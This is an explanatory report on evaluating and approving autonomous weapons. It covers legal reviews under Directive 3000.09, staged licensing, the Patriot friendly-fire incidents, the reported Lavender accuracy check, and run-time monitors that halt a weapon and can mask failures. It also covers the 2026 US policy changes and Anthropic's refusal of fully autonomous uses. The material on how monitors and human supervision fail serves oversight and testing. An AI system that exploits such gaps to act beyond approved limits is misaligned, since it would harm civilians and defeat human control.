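Directive 3000.09 adds a separate review by senior officials for many autonomous weapons. A modified weapon needs this review again if its algorithms, missions, environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ enough to fall outside the original approval. The directive is being revised, so these rules may change.

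Lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether the tyre update needs a new review under these rules, because the word "substantially" is open to judgement. The weapon still attacks tanks for the same purpose, which suggests that no new review is necessary. But its algorithm has changed in response to a new countermeasure, and it may now attack silage heaps.

The legal effect of a change is better judged by whether it could lead the weapon to attack objects that the approved version would have left alone than by how much of the software changes. In an earlier example, the weapon attacked anything that scored above 0.65, and about 1 bus in 740 scored that high. Lowering the threshold to 0.50 changes a single number, but on the same bell curve about 1 bus in 44 would then exceed it.

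Two US Army lawyers argue in the institute's article that the central office can't keep pace with changes that may have to happen within hours. They suggest letting legal advisers in military units do preliminary reviews, or having the central office review a base system once and leaving later modifications to legal staff in the theatre of war. They also propose a faster central board that would use AI to help set priorities.

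These proposals would shorten the wait for a legal opinion, but the force would still need test results. A lawyer in the field can quickly confirm that an update is meant to find disguised tanks. But without tests on other objects, neither that lawyer nor a central board can know what else the update does.

### Reviewing a weapon that keeps learning

The most widely supported proposal for weapons that learn in service is to repeat the legal review for as long as they are used. This is hard to reconcile with Article 36, which is meant to prevent unlawful use rather than discover it afterwards. If reviewers consider only what a weapon has already learned, it may have fought for weeks in ways no lawyer examined. Each review would therefore have to cover both the weapon's present behaviour and whatever it might reasonably learn before the next one.

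Some learning might not require a new review. If a weapon learns how far ahead of a moving tank to aim, it does the same task more efficiently. But if it learns to attack closer to civilians than the original review assumed, the legal risk has changed, even if it destroys more tanks. A single change can both improve performance and change the legal risk. For example, a model that becomes better at finding half-hidden tanks may also become more likely to attack half-hidden tractors.

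Monitoring alone can't keep the weapon within what reviewers have approved. If its error rate could double after 100 flights, a test that needs hundreds or thousands of verified engagements would detect the change too late. The designers would have to limit what the weapon can learn between reviews, for example by letting the learning model only veto attacks.

Hua (2020), in *Machine Learning Weapons and International Humanitarian Law*, is more optimistic, arguing that learning weapons could eventually follow the law of war better than people because they could process far more information. Hua adopts the legal scholar Alan Schuller's test, under which a weapon is acceptable if its compliance with the law is reasonably predictable. A weapon that met this test would not need a person to approve each attack. Hua adds that developers should make compliance as predictable as feasible, and that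 human control is most useful during design, testing and verification.

Hua suggests that the ability to override a weapon could sometimes increase civilian harm, because a supervisor might reject an unusual choice that was the safest. The main example is AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. It surpassed human players and discovered moves that people had not considered.

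The comparison with Go is weak in one important respect, because every game of Go gave AlphaGo Zero a clear result to learn from, while a weapon may never receive confirmation of whether it hit a tank or a bus. Hua accepts that constant learning makes a system's behaviour hard to foresee. This makes Schuller's test very difficult to pass, because evaluators would have to show that compliance is predictable for versions of the model that do not exist yet. The test is easier to apply to periodic updates, because evaluators can examine each new version before the force uses it.

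### Approving changes in advance

Medical device regulation in the United States offers a compromise between reviewing every update from the beginning and reviewing none. Since December 2022, the law has explicitly allowed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve certain future changes to a device in advance. The manufacturer submits a "predetermined change control plan" that describes the changes, sets out how it will develop, test and install them, and assesses their risks. Once the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again for each one. The FDA expects the changes to keep the device within its intended use.

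A plan for the notional weapon could let engineers retrain it to recognise new disguises on types of vehicle it is already allowed to attack. The plan would exclude new types of target, new terrain and lower score thresholds. Each update would have to pass tests for expected side effects, a comparison with the originally approved version, and a separate test on ambulances and other protected objects. A legal adviser in theatre would confirm that the change fell within the plan. This arrangement resembles the Lieber Institute's option of one central review followed by local reviews of modifications.

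But medical devices are easier to update safely. A hospital can often check a diagnosis later with a biopsy or another scan, while a force may never verify an engagement. Tumours do not change their appearance because of detection software, so a manufacturer can usually collect representative cases before releasing an update. Engineers responding to the tyres might have only a few pictures of disguised tanks, and the enemy could change the disguise again before they finished testing. A doctor also usually sees a device's output before treating the patient, whereas nobody checks the notional weapon's labels before it attacks.

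Advance approval is therefore easiest to justify for changes that make the weapon hold its fire more often. If a force discovers that a local ambulance looks like a target, it could run a short test and then add a rule against attacking anything of that shape. Changes that allow more attacks need the full set of tests, even when the changes are urgent. If the force can't finish those tests in time, it can keep the old version and accept that the weapon will miss tanks with tyres for a while, or have a person approve attacks on them.

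The plan also needs an end date, because a series of permitted changes can add up to a weapon that the original reviewers would not have approved. Richard and colleagues recommend stating in advance when evidence expires and who is responsible for the remaining uncertainty. For the notional weapon, the approval could lapse after five updates or 90 days, whichever came first, or sooner if the measured error rate had risen by more than a stated amount since the original approval.

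## Granting independence in stages

A force can permit the notional weapon to do one task in one set of conditions, collect evidence, and then widen or withdraw the permission. This makes the evaluator's job easier, because evidence about daytime flights over farmland only has to justify use in those conditions. But much of the new evidence comes from use under human supervision and is easy to misread.

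### Licences for machines

Tate, Grier and colleagues (2016) developed this approach for the Institute for Defense Analyses in *A Framework for Evidence-Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems*. They compare it to licensing drivers. An authority grants a driver's licence for certain vehicles on public roads, based on a course, a road test and the applicant's record. The licence does not guarantee that the driver will never crash. Similarly, an authority would license an autonomous system for stated missions, in stated environments, under a stated plan for how people will use it.

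Tate (2019), in *Assured Dependability for Autonomous Systems*, adds that an authority might certify only particular combinations of people and system. A licence for the notional weapon with specially trained supervisors would then not cover its use by other crews.

The supporting record can include mathematical proofs about the software, test results, comparisons of the system's behaviour with its designers' predictions, and its history of use in similar conditions. Tate and colleagues give the example of a reconnaissance drone that plans its own route and has most trouble with wind and tall obstacles. The authority might first license it for light winds over flat ground, then for either stronger winds or obstructed ground, and only later for both together. A force could field the drone as soon as its licensed tasks were useful enough, and use data from those flights to support a wider licence.

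A system that learns in service would need new tests periodically, after particular events, or both. If the results were worse, the authority could narrow the licence, or the force could reset the system to the version it first fielded. Software that compares the system's decisions with a standard during use could also trigger a recall. The framework does not specify who the authority should be. Tate notes that some American military safety boards already operate much like certifying bodies, but that their work is poorly integrated with the rest of development and testing.

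The framework depends on being able to tell good behaviour from bad, at least afterwards. Tate and colleagues point out that choosing a good path over rough ground is hard, but seeing that a robot has got stuck is easy. Targeting often lacks such a clear result. In 2016, Tate and colleagues judged the available test methods insufficient to support fielding systems that learn.

In its 2025 guidebook, the Department of Defense describes a similar method called task-based certification. Evaluators test whether the system can perform the tasks needed for a mission, instead of checking each requirement separately. They break complex tasks into smaller ones, measure each in realistic scenarios, and withhold certification where the evidence is too weak. The department warns that the scenarios take time to develop, that scoring can be subjective, and that the method assumes the system will improve.

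Independent engagement is hard to divide in this way. For the notional weapon, finding armoured vehicles, staying inside the permitted area and breaking off when a crew surrenders could be three separate tasks. A force that has certified only the first two can let the weapon search and propose targets, but not attack alone where crews might surrender.

### A ladder for the notional weapon

| Stage | What it teaches | What would justify the next stage | What would send the weapon back |
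|---|---|---|---|
| Silent running: the system labels what crews see but shows them nothing | Its error rates on real scenes | About 3,000 independent flights on which it would have made no false engagement | More errors than in the original tests |
| Proposing targets: a person must approve each attack | Whether people catch its mistakes | Operators reject nearly all planted errors, and checks of rejected proposals agree with the silent results | Operators approve planted errors, or more proposals are wrong |
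| Acting under supervision: it attacks unless a person stops it | How the whole weapon behaves in flight, and whether supervisors react in time | It meets the full standard even if every attack that a supervisor stopped counts as carried out | A false engagement, or an attempt to stop one that came too late |
| Acting alone in a narrow envelope | Very little, unless the force investigates the results | For a wider envelope, new tests in the added conditions | A false engagement, an expired approval, or conditions outside the envelope |

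Silent running is the cheapest way to gather evidence because ordinary reconnaissance aircraft can carry the software. At 50 flights a day, a force could complete 2,995 flights in 60 days, and the roughly 7,500 missions needed for the claim about lawful targets in 150 days if the traffic and the enemy's behaviour stayed comparable for that long. People would still have to establish what each object was. Because the crew steers the aircraft, the system also doesn't get the views it would have had in its own attack dive.

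Directive 3000.09 counts a supervised weapon as autonomous, so any senior review it requires is due before supervised attacks begin, rather than when the force wants to remove the supervisor.

The force also needs a rule for what to do after a false engagement. If the weapon is exactly at its limit of one in 1,000 missions and flies ten missions a day, it will have a false engagement about every 100 days. Showing that it still meets the limit after one false engagement would take about 4,740 missions in total without a second, or well over a year at ten a day. A reasonable rule is to suspend independent attacks until investigators find the cause. Restarting from the first stage every time would ground even a weapon that met the limit, and resuming at once would mean that exceeding the limit had no consequence.

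Some weapons should stay at a lower stage of independence permanently. Granting independence in stages can lead people to expect that every system will advance, especially once a programme has paid for the higher stages. But a system that finds hidden tanks well and sometimes confuses them with harvesters may be most useful proposing targets to people.

### What supervised results leave out

Suppose the system proposes 1,000 targets, of which 900 are armoured vehicles and 100 are other objects. Operators approve 880 of the armoured vehicles and 20 of the other objects. The force inspects everything it attacked and finds that 20 of the 900 attacks, or 2.2 per cent, were false. If the system had acted alone, it would have attacked all 1,000 objects, and 10 per cent of its attacks would have been false.

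Evaluators can't work out the 10 per cent from the results of approved attacks. The 100 rejected proposals might all have been mistakes, or all real targets that the operators wrongly spared, so the share of wrong proposals could be anything from 2 to 12 per cent. To narrow this range, the force has to investigate a random sample of the rejected proposals, for example by sending a second drone.

The record becomes more misleading if operators start to defer to the system. Suppose that after a few months they approve all 1,000 proposals. The system hasn't changed, but the number of false attacks has risen from 20 to 100. Because the operators' agreement has also risen, from 90 to 100 per cent, a force that treated approval as proof of a correct label would conclude that the system no longer made mistakes.

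Good performance encourages such deference. If 1 proposal in 1,000 is wrong and a supervisor sees 20 a day, a mistake turns up about once every 50 days. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, concludes from 35 years of work on air defence that people are very poor at staying vigilant under these conditions, and that calling for reliable supervision of a complex automated system is often unreasonable. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions.

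Evaluators can measure deference by mixing recorded mistakes into practice sessions in which no weapon can fire. If a group of operators rejects all of 29 independent planted errors, evaluators can be 95 per cent confident that the group catches at least 90 per cent of errors like those. The force would have to repeat the exercise, because operators' attention may fade after the first week. Operators who know they are practising may also be more careful than on a real mission.

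### Patriot's automatic mode

The Patriot air-defence system shows how success at one task can lead a force to trust a machine with another. Patriot did not learn from data, but the Army still had to decide how much to let it do alone. In semi-automatic mode an operator had to authorise each engagement, while in automatic mode the system fired unless an operator stopped it. One of the contractor's engineers told Hawley that the logic of the automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system built to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot worked at lower altitudes, where aircraft and missiles are easier to confuse, and the Army's first guidance in the 1980s was not to use the automatic mode.

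That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when crews used the automatic mode against Iraqi Scuds because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a person to manage each step. According to Hawley, the Army was so pleased with Patriot that it trusted the mode more than the evidence warranted, then reduced its crews' experience and training. There had been anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft. Hawley had warned about these problems in an unpublished 1992 paper.

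By 2003 Patriot was operating among thousands of friendly flights for every enemy missile, and its crews shot down the two friendly aircraft described earlier. The system classified the first, a British Tornado, as a missile that homes in on radars, and the crew fired in self-defence, as the rules allowed. Commanders then left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready.

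In the second case this safeguard failed. Radar interference produced a false missile track, and an officer ordered crews to bring their launchers to ready. Hawley explains that the officer only meant to prepare, but the system was in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. With no real missile to intercept, the interceptor homed in on an American F-18. A person had formally taken the last step without intending to attack. Supervisors therefore need to practise with the exact controls they will use, and evaluators should count it as a failure if an order to prepare can start an attack.

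The Air Force, which controlled Patriot's operations, then withdrew Patriot's permission to engage anything without specific authorisation, even in self-defence. The decision shows that a force can take permission back during a war. But ballistic missiles often leave too little time to ask, so the decision also left Patriot unable to do its job. Luckily, no more missiles came. A force that plans to reduce a weapon's independence in an emergency should check beforehand that the weapon will still be useful, or that something else can replace it.

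There was earlier evidence for narrowing Patriot's permission. The Defense Science Board reports that the electronic system for identifying friendly aircraft had also performed poorly in many training exercises, and that crews were trained to trust Patriot's software, which suited heavy missile attacks but not a sky full of friendly aircraft. The Board cautions that there is often too little data to establish the exact causes of such incidents, so a stricter licence might not have saved the two aircraft. Still, if the licence had covered only attacks by many missiles in a nearly empty sky, the Army would have had to consider new evidence before using the automatic mode in Iraq.

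### The reported check of Lavender

A more recent case involves people instead of vehicles or aircraft. Lavender, software that the Israeli military uses in Gaza, does not fire weapons. +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation based on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, describes it as a learning system that rates residents from 1 to 100 for how likely they are to be militants. About two weeks into the war that began in October 2023, intelligence staff reportedly checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had selected. They found that Lavender was right about these people's affiliation with Hamas 90 per cent of the time, and the army then approved sweeping use of its results. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

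The Israel Defence Forces (IDF) rejects this account. In a reply that The Guardian published as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), it denied using an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether someone is one. The IDF (2024) describes Lavender as a database that organises existing intelligence, and says its rules require an analyst to assess each target independently and a commander to approve each strike. The reply gives no figures for how long analysts take or how often they reject a suggestion.

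Outsiders can't settle the dispute. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis from the British defence institute RUSI, concludes that nobody can fully check the reports without access to the military's systems. Human Rights Watch (2024) cites a 2023 presentation in which an Israeli intelligence officer described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists", and believes the tool was Lavender or was built on the same technology. The presentation is hard to reconcile with the army's denial, but it does not show how analysts used the tool during the war.

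If the press account is accurate, the random sample was a sound way to start, and it was large enough to measure an error rate near 10 per cent. With 30 errors among 300 people, for example, the true rate would probably lie between 7 and 14 per cent. The problem is how the army reportedly used the result. Its officers told +972 Magazine that the system marked as many as 37,000 people at its peak. If 10 per cent were marked wrongly, that would be about 3,700 people, and checking whether each target was male would miss nearly all the men among them.

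The 90 per cent accuracy figure may not even have applied to those 37,000. The same officers said that on days with too few targets, they lowered the score a person needed to count as a target. Suppose 10,000 people score above the old threshold and 90 per cent of them are militants. If a lower threshold adds another 10,000 people, of whom 60 per cent are militants, accuracy over the whole group falls to 75 per cent. A force would need a new sample after each change of threshold, as it would after changing the software.

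The people checking the sample also tested for affiliation with Hamas, which isn't the same as being a lawful target. One source told +972 Magazine that the training data included civil defence workers labelled as Hamas operatives. If the checkers used an equally loose definition, they would have counted some civilians as correct results. Even an accurate rating would not prevent later errors, such as attacking whoever now had a militant's old phone.

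### Limits on time, area and target type

When a weapon acts alone in a narrow envelope, the force limits where it may go, for how long and what it may attack. The time limit is needed because reconnaissance goes out of date. The assurance case for the notional weapon allowed launches only where reconnaissance had found no more than five objects other than armoured vehicles. If ten more vehicles enter the area each hour and the weapon searches for 30 minutes, it may examine ten objects instead of five. At a false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000, wrong labels alone could then cause a false engagement on one mission in 1,000, which uses up the entire limit on false engagements.

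A weapon can keep to an area limit only as accurately as it can navigate. If jamming can shift the position it calculates by 300 metres, the programmed boundary has to lie at least 300 metres inside the approved one. For an approved square with sides of 2 kilometres, that leaves a square with sides of 1.4 kilometres, or about half the area.

Limits on target type offer weaker protection, because the weapon identifies target types with the same model whose mistakes the limits are supposed to contain. A measurement that does not depend on the model can help a little. The weapon could estimate an object's length from its distance and refuse to attack anything shorter than an armoured vehicle, which would spare most small cars but not buses.

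### Monitors that halt the weapon

A run-time monitor, like the safety monitor on the X-62A, checks during the mission that the system stays within set limits. The Department of Defense describes it as a predictable "wrapper" around the autonomous software, with authority to take over and bring the system to a safe condition. The notional weapon's monitor could halt an attack if the weapon left its area, ran out of time, lost a sensor or flew into fog. These rules are easier to test than the recognition model, but engineers also have to decide how a weapon that can't land should halt safely. It could, for example, fly to an empty field chosen before launch.

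The Department of Defense calls it a significant challenge to describe a safety boundary with many dimensions and check it in real time. A person can easily understand a rule such as "no snow," but the monitor has to rely on a measurement, which may not register a thin layer of snow in the shade. If a rule halts the weapon when it detects more than five other objects, the monitor depends on the weapon's own detector to count them, so it won't count any objects the detector misses.

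Even a perfect monitor can't check the recognition model's labels. If the weapon mistakes a bus inside the envelope for an armoured carrier, or targets a tank whose crew has just surrendered, the attack breaks none of the monitor's rules and goes ahead.

Monitors can also hide problems from the people who rely on them. Tate and colleagues describe a fault in the Boeing 787's position-reporting equipment. Its software checked for misaligned data and corrected it, but nobody monitored how that software performed in tests, so the developers did not know how often the data were misaligned or how long the system took to recover. Similarly, a weapon whose monitor halts it on 40 of 100 missions may have a perfect record of attacks, even though it repeatedly reaches conditions outside its licence. The force should record every halt, find out what the weapon would have attacked if it had not been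 halted, and count those results when deciding whether to widen the licence.

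## Who approves independent engagement, and on what evidence

An official has to decide whether a weapon's test results are good enough for it to attack on its own. For American weapons, Directive 3000.09 sets out who makes that decision and what they have to check.

### Which weapons need senior approval

Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before fielding. The under secretary of defense for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-highest US military officer, take part in both decisions. The third official is the under secretary for research before development and the under secretary for acquisition before fielding.

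The Department of Defense exempts some weapons from this review. Semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode are exempt. So are operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, crewed vehicles or deployed drones by attacking equipment rather than people. For bases and crewed vehicles, the incoming attack must also be urgent or too large to handle target by target. The last exemption covers non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, which could include some kinds of jamming.

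Patriot's automatic mode would probably be exempt from senior review when it protects a base from missiles, because an operator can stop it and its targets are equipment. The 2003 attacks on friendly aircraft therefore involved a kind of weapon that might not need this review today. The exemption covers only the review, so the directive's testing rules still apply.

The notional weapon needs both approvals. Adding a supervisor would not change this, because the weapon searches for targets instead of defending anything. A force also cannot avoid the second approval by calling the weapon a prototype, because the directive counts any operational use as fielding, however the weapon was acquired.

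The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review only in cases of urgent military need, at the request of any one of the four officials who conduct it. Engineers would still have to test the weapon under the usual rules, but no senior official would have to check the results before soldiers used it.

### What "sufficient confidence" means

Under the directive, testing must give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work as expected against an enemy who adapts. It must also show that the weapon finishes its attacks within the time and area its commander intended, and otherwise breaks off or asks an operator for input. The directive does not put a number on sufficient confidence. It ties the standard of testing to the potential consequences of an unintended engagement, which is reasonable because a drone can do more harm over a town than over a desert, but it gives no scale for turning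 those consequences into an acceptable error rate.

The directive makes the under secretary for research responsible for overseeing the establishment of "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" for autonomy in weapons, but it does not specify them.

The table compares some of the things officials must verify before fielding with what the developers of the notional weapon could show them.

| What officials must verify | What the developers could show | What officials would still have to judge |
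|---|---|---|
| Tests covered realistic conditions, including enemy action | 29,956 independent images without an error, range flights, hostile testing | Whether 1 wrong label in 10,000 is rare enough, and how soon the enemy will adapt |
| Engineers can reprogram the system fast enough to correct unintended behaviour | A retrained model, installed within days | Whether retraining has introduced new faults |
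| The force will monitor changes in surroundings, data and use | Records of halted attacks and a plan to investigate a random sample of strikes | Whether anyone will investigate strikes behind enemy lines |
| Lawyers have completed their review | A legal opinion on the tested version | Whether later updates fall within that opinion |

Officials could approve the notional weapon on this evidence even though it does not meet its own draft standard, because the directive doesn't require them to apply that standard. A more cautious group could reject a weapon with much better evidence. A single risk limit for all weapons would not solve this, because a gun that defends a ship and a drone that hunts tanks carry very different risks. A better rule would have each programme propose a limit before testing and the approving officials record the limit they accepted. The department's testing guidebook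 already advises programmes to document acceptable risk, so the directive would only have to make this compulsory and require the officials to sign for the limit they accepted.

The directive does not require a person to approve each attack. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which a commander might do before launch by choosing where and when the system operates. Officials sometimes describe the directive as stricter than this. In NOTUS's June 2026 article *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a defence official says that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities.

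### The revision ordered in June 2026

The White House memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update to the directive within 90 days, by 3 September. No revised text appears to be public as of early December. The 2023 version is therefore the latest that outsiders can examine, though the department may have changed its internal practice.

The memorandum could push the revision in different directions. It calls for "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", which could mean fewer reviews. It also requires military AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and calls for rigorous testing. It defines a robust system as one that maintains its performance in a variety of circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". If this is read literally, an evaluator can't promise it for the notional weapon, because the test results apply only inside the weapon's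 operating envelope. A more practical reading is that the weapon should detect when it has left the envelope and not fire.

The same memorandum gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days, until 3 October, to submit standard methods for testing AI. White House officials review the methods before they are published "where appropriate", so some may stay secret. The memorandum also calls for a plan that includes a test range for national security AI, if Congress provides the money. The methods and the range could both help evaluators, particularly if the range had more varied vehicles and terrain than existing ranges.

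Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, objected to the short deadline in a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. Gallego (2026) warns that weaker safeguards could lead to attacks on friendly forces and on civilians in allied countries. He adds that an enemy might provoke such an attack to get the host country to close its bases or airspace to American forces. If he is right, the harm from a false engagement depends partly on where it happens. A force might then need a stricter limit in an allied country than in enemy territory, even if the weapon and the traffic were the same.

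Michael Horowitz, whose job was to update the directive under President Biden, is less worried about the revision. He told NOTUS that the current text was written to accommodate new technology, and that he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. Commanders have a strong reason to reject a weapon that crashes or misses, but they have less chance to notice one that hits the wrong vehicles out of sight. This incentive therefore protects civilians less well than the mission.

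Meanwhile, demand for autonomous weapons is growing. The Pentagon wants a new headquarters for drone warfare to reach its first level of readiness by 1 October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Under the 2023 text, that command would need the same approvals as any other. If a weapon was exempt from senior review, commanders need specific approval before they use or modify it for a purpose that isn't exempt.

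### The Senate's draft law

On 10 June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft of the annual defense bill that would make the directive's review process part of US law, so a defense secretary could no longer change it without Congress. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft largely endorses lethal autonomous weapons, urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology, and sets criteria for testing the weapons.

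Some of its requirements go beyond the directive. Weapons would have to let human operators supervise them, include a way to stop an attack, give their controllers adequate monitoring data, and record how they selected targets. Taken literally, these rules could exclude the notional weapon, which nobody can supervise after launch. A lawyer for the manufacturer might reply that the commander supervises the weapon by setting its area and hours, and that the code that halts it at the boundary counts as a way to stop an attack. The final wording would have to settle whether these measures are enough, because the rule matters most for weapons that work without a radio link.

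The draft would also create a central store of data on failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, which could be its most useful part for evaluators. Patriot's near misses with friendly aircraft before 2003 were known mainly through anecdotes, and a shared record would have made a pattern easier to see. NOTUS reports that the department would also have to share details of its AI safety testing with Congress.

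The draft is no more precise than the directive on the main question. It would require the Pentagon's test office to make sure that weapons are "sufficiently robust to minimize failures", which repeats the directive's wording. NOTUS notes that the draft does not say what appropriate human judgement would look like. Mike Rounds, a Republican senator from South Dakota, told NOTUS that any policy on AI may be out of date within six months. That is a good reason to keep technical test methods out of a law, but a duty to state a limit and report failures would not go out of date so quickly.

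As of mid-June, the full Senate had not yet voted on the draft. A committee's draft has no legal force until both houses pass the same text and the president signs it or Congress overrides his veto.

### Whether the testers can do the work

Much of this depends on the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, the Pentagon office that independently checks whether weapons work before they reach soldiers. The directive makes the office responsible for overseeing realistic test standards and evaluating whether the autonomous weapons it oversees have met them.

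In May 2025 Hegseth ordered large cuts to the office. A June 2026 GAO audit lists 89 civilian positions in the office's main branches before the order, 30 a month later and 45 in January 2026. The land warfare branch fell from 19 positions to 5. Over about the same period, the number of weapons programmes the office oversaw fell from 265 to 173. On those figures, the number of programmes per position rose from about three to nearly four. Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) gives 126 authorised positions before the cuts, which would make the increase larger.

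Some of the 92 programmes left the list because they had been cancelled or had completed their tests. But the office's staff told GAO that they now had more programmes than before, programmes outside their expertise, or both. They said this raised the risk that weapons would reach soldiers with undocumented problems. GAO also found that the changes had streamlined some processes, and it did not cite a known case of a faulty weapon in service.

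The gap is widest in the Pentagon's fast-track programmes, which skip some of the usual steps in buying weapons. Congress gave the office $10.6 million in 2024 to oversee more of them, but Defense News reports that by February 2026 it was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110. The fast track falls outside the office's formal mandate, and staff worried that the armed services could use it to avoid legally required tests. The figures don't show how many of the other 95 or so programmes are autonomous weapons, or how dangerous they are.

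Directive 3000.09 closes part of this gap, because its testing rules apply whether or not a programme is on the office's list. A fast-track version of the notional weapon would still need realistic tests and, unless the deputy secretary waived it, senior review. However, its own service could plan the tests, run them and report the results without the independent office checking its work. The senior officials judging the evidence would then have less help from people who could recognise that 30,000 images from 300 flights provide much less evidence than 30,000 independent tests.

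The Senate's draft law would give the Pentagon's test office a statutory duty to check autonomous weapons. But the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association.

GAO's October 2026 audit (GAO-27-107837) examined how the Pentagon carries out its policy of "Responsible AI", its term for making AI safe and trustworthy. The audit included a survey about ten AI projects, one from each of ten military organisations, and the uses it covered included automatic target recognition.

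Officials on three of the ten projects did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment, while the other seven said someone would. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) adds that four had not identified operational risks, and that four said none of their project's requirements matched the department's own principles for responsible AI. GAO cautions that ten cases can't represent the department, which counted 378 AI projects in February 2026. Even if the ten had been chosen at random, three out of ten would be consistent with anything from 7 to 65 per cent of all projects. The survey took place in summer 2025, so some teams may have made monitoring plans since then. The survey is good evidence that such gaps exist, but it does not show how common they are or whether they affect weapons.

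The audit matters for weapons approval because the directive requires AI in weapons to be consistent with the department's plan for responsible AI, and officials have to verify that it is. By April 2026, 29 of the plan's 64 lines of work were unfinished. The division in charge of the plan had filled three of its ten authorised positions and did not expect to fill the rest soon.

The directive also calls for data sources that the relevant personnel can audit. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a blog post about the same audit, reports a complaint in an Air Force response that suppliers' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or other characteristics. Without access to the data, an evaluator could not look for near copies in the test set or check how often the labels were wrong. A buyer can avoid this by writing data access into the contract, which is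 much easier before signing than after. The department agreed with GAO's recommendations to address the division's staffing needs and to give the department's responsible AI council a charter.

### British rules

Britain's main rulebook for military AI is JSP 936, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024. It covers AI throughout the department, from office software to weapons, and turns five ethical principles into duties for the people who plan, build and use a system. Senior officers in each part of the department are responsible for compliance. Teams have to assess ethical risks throughout a system's life and refer the most serious ones to more senior officials.

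Like the American directive, JSP 936 relies mainly on responsible people and documented processes instead of a fixed error rate. In the United States, senior review depends on whether a weapon can select and engage targets without an operator. British scrutiny depends more on the risk of the particular use, so a decision aid that suggests targets to a crew could also receive close attention. This approach suits software such as Maven, which the American review does not cover, but it leaves more to the judgement of the team that first rates the risk.

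British policy opposes weapons that operate without "context-appropriate human involvement", a phrase that sounds stricter than the American one about human judgement. But Britain accepts that people can sometimes exercise control by setting a system's operating limits in advance, so it is unclear whether the notional weapon would be acceptable. A British commander could argue that choosing a small area, a short time and one type of target is enough involvement. A critic could answer that a person who can't see or stop the attack is no longer involved when it matters.

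### Talks at the United Nations

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than a decade under a treaty on conventional weapons. Decisions under the treaty require consensus, so one country can block an agreement. The Congressional Research Service (2026) reported in March that international forums still had no agreed definition of a lethal autonomous weapon.

The drafts that the Geneva group has discussed would prohibit weapons that nobody can use without breaking the law of war, and place limits on the rest. The limits under discussion include restrictions on the types of target and the duration and area of an attack, as well as requirements for testing and training. Most of these are also part of the operating envelope. The group's mandate required it to report to a conference of the treaty's members scheduled for November 2026.

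Some governments want to move the subject to the UN General Assembly, which decides by majority vote. In December 2024, 166 countries voted for further consultations, with 3 against and 15 abstaining. A treaty negotiated by majority vote could be stronger than one that needs every country's consent. But it would bind only the countries that joined it, and the countries building these weapons would have the most reason to stay out.

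### The case for speed

Hegseth thinks waiting can be more dangerous than fielding an imperfect system. In a November 2025 speech quoted by Defense News, he said, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy applies this reasoning, treating moving too slowly as a greater danger than AI that does not quite do what its developers intended.

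There are serious reasons to field a weapon before testing it. Soldiers can die because a useful weapon is still on a test range, and a long test can lose its value if the enemy changes its disguises in the meantime. Whether to test first depends largely on how soon a flaw would become visible in use. Suppose a good weapon provides 10 units of value a month, and a badly flawed one does 40 units of harm a month until the force withdraws it. There is a 10 per cent chance that the weapon is badly flawed, which a three-month test would reveal. Waiting for the test loses an average of 0.9 × 10 × 3, or 27 units of value. Fielding the weapon at once does an average of 0.1 × 40, or 4 units of harm, for each month the flaw goes unnoticed. Testing first is therefore better if the flaw would stay hidden for more than about seven months.

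The case for fielding a weapon quickly is therefore strong when its faults soon become obvious, such as an engine that stalls or a radio that fails in the rain. It is much weaker for false engagements, which may go unnoticed for years if nobody inspects the wrecks. A force can also field the weapon early but delay its independence, with a person approving each attack while silent tests continue. This keeps much of the benefit of early fielding, except where jamming cuts the link to the operator.

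More testers could check a programme's data and plan its trials sooner, so the argument for speed doesn't justify having fewer of them at the Pentagon. Cutting their number saves money, but programmes may then have to wait longer for independent scrutiny or do without it.

### Anthropic's refusal

In February 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, refused to let the Pentagon use them in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that today's most advanced AI systems are not reliable enough to run such weapons. He did not object to partly autonomous weapons, and he accepted that fully autonomous ones might one day be important for national defence.

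The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The company challenged the label in court and, according to Bot Mutiny, asked a federal appeals court in October to rehear the case. The White House memorandum of June 2026 backed the government in the underlying dispute. It orders agencies to ensure that no company can block the use of an AI system that soldiers depend on. It also orders them, as far as the law permits, to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies.

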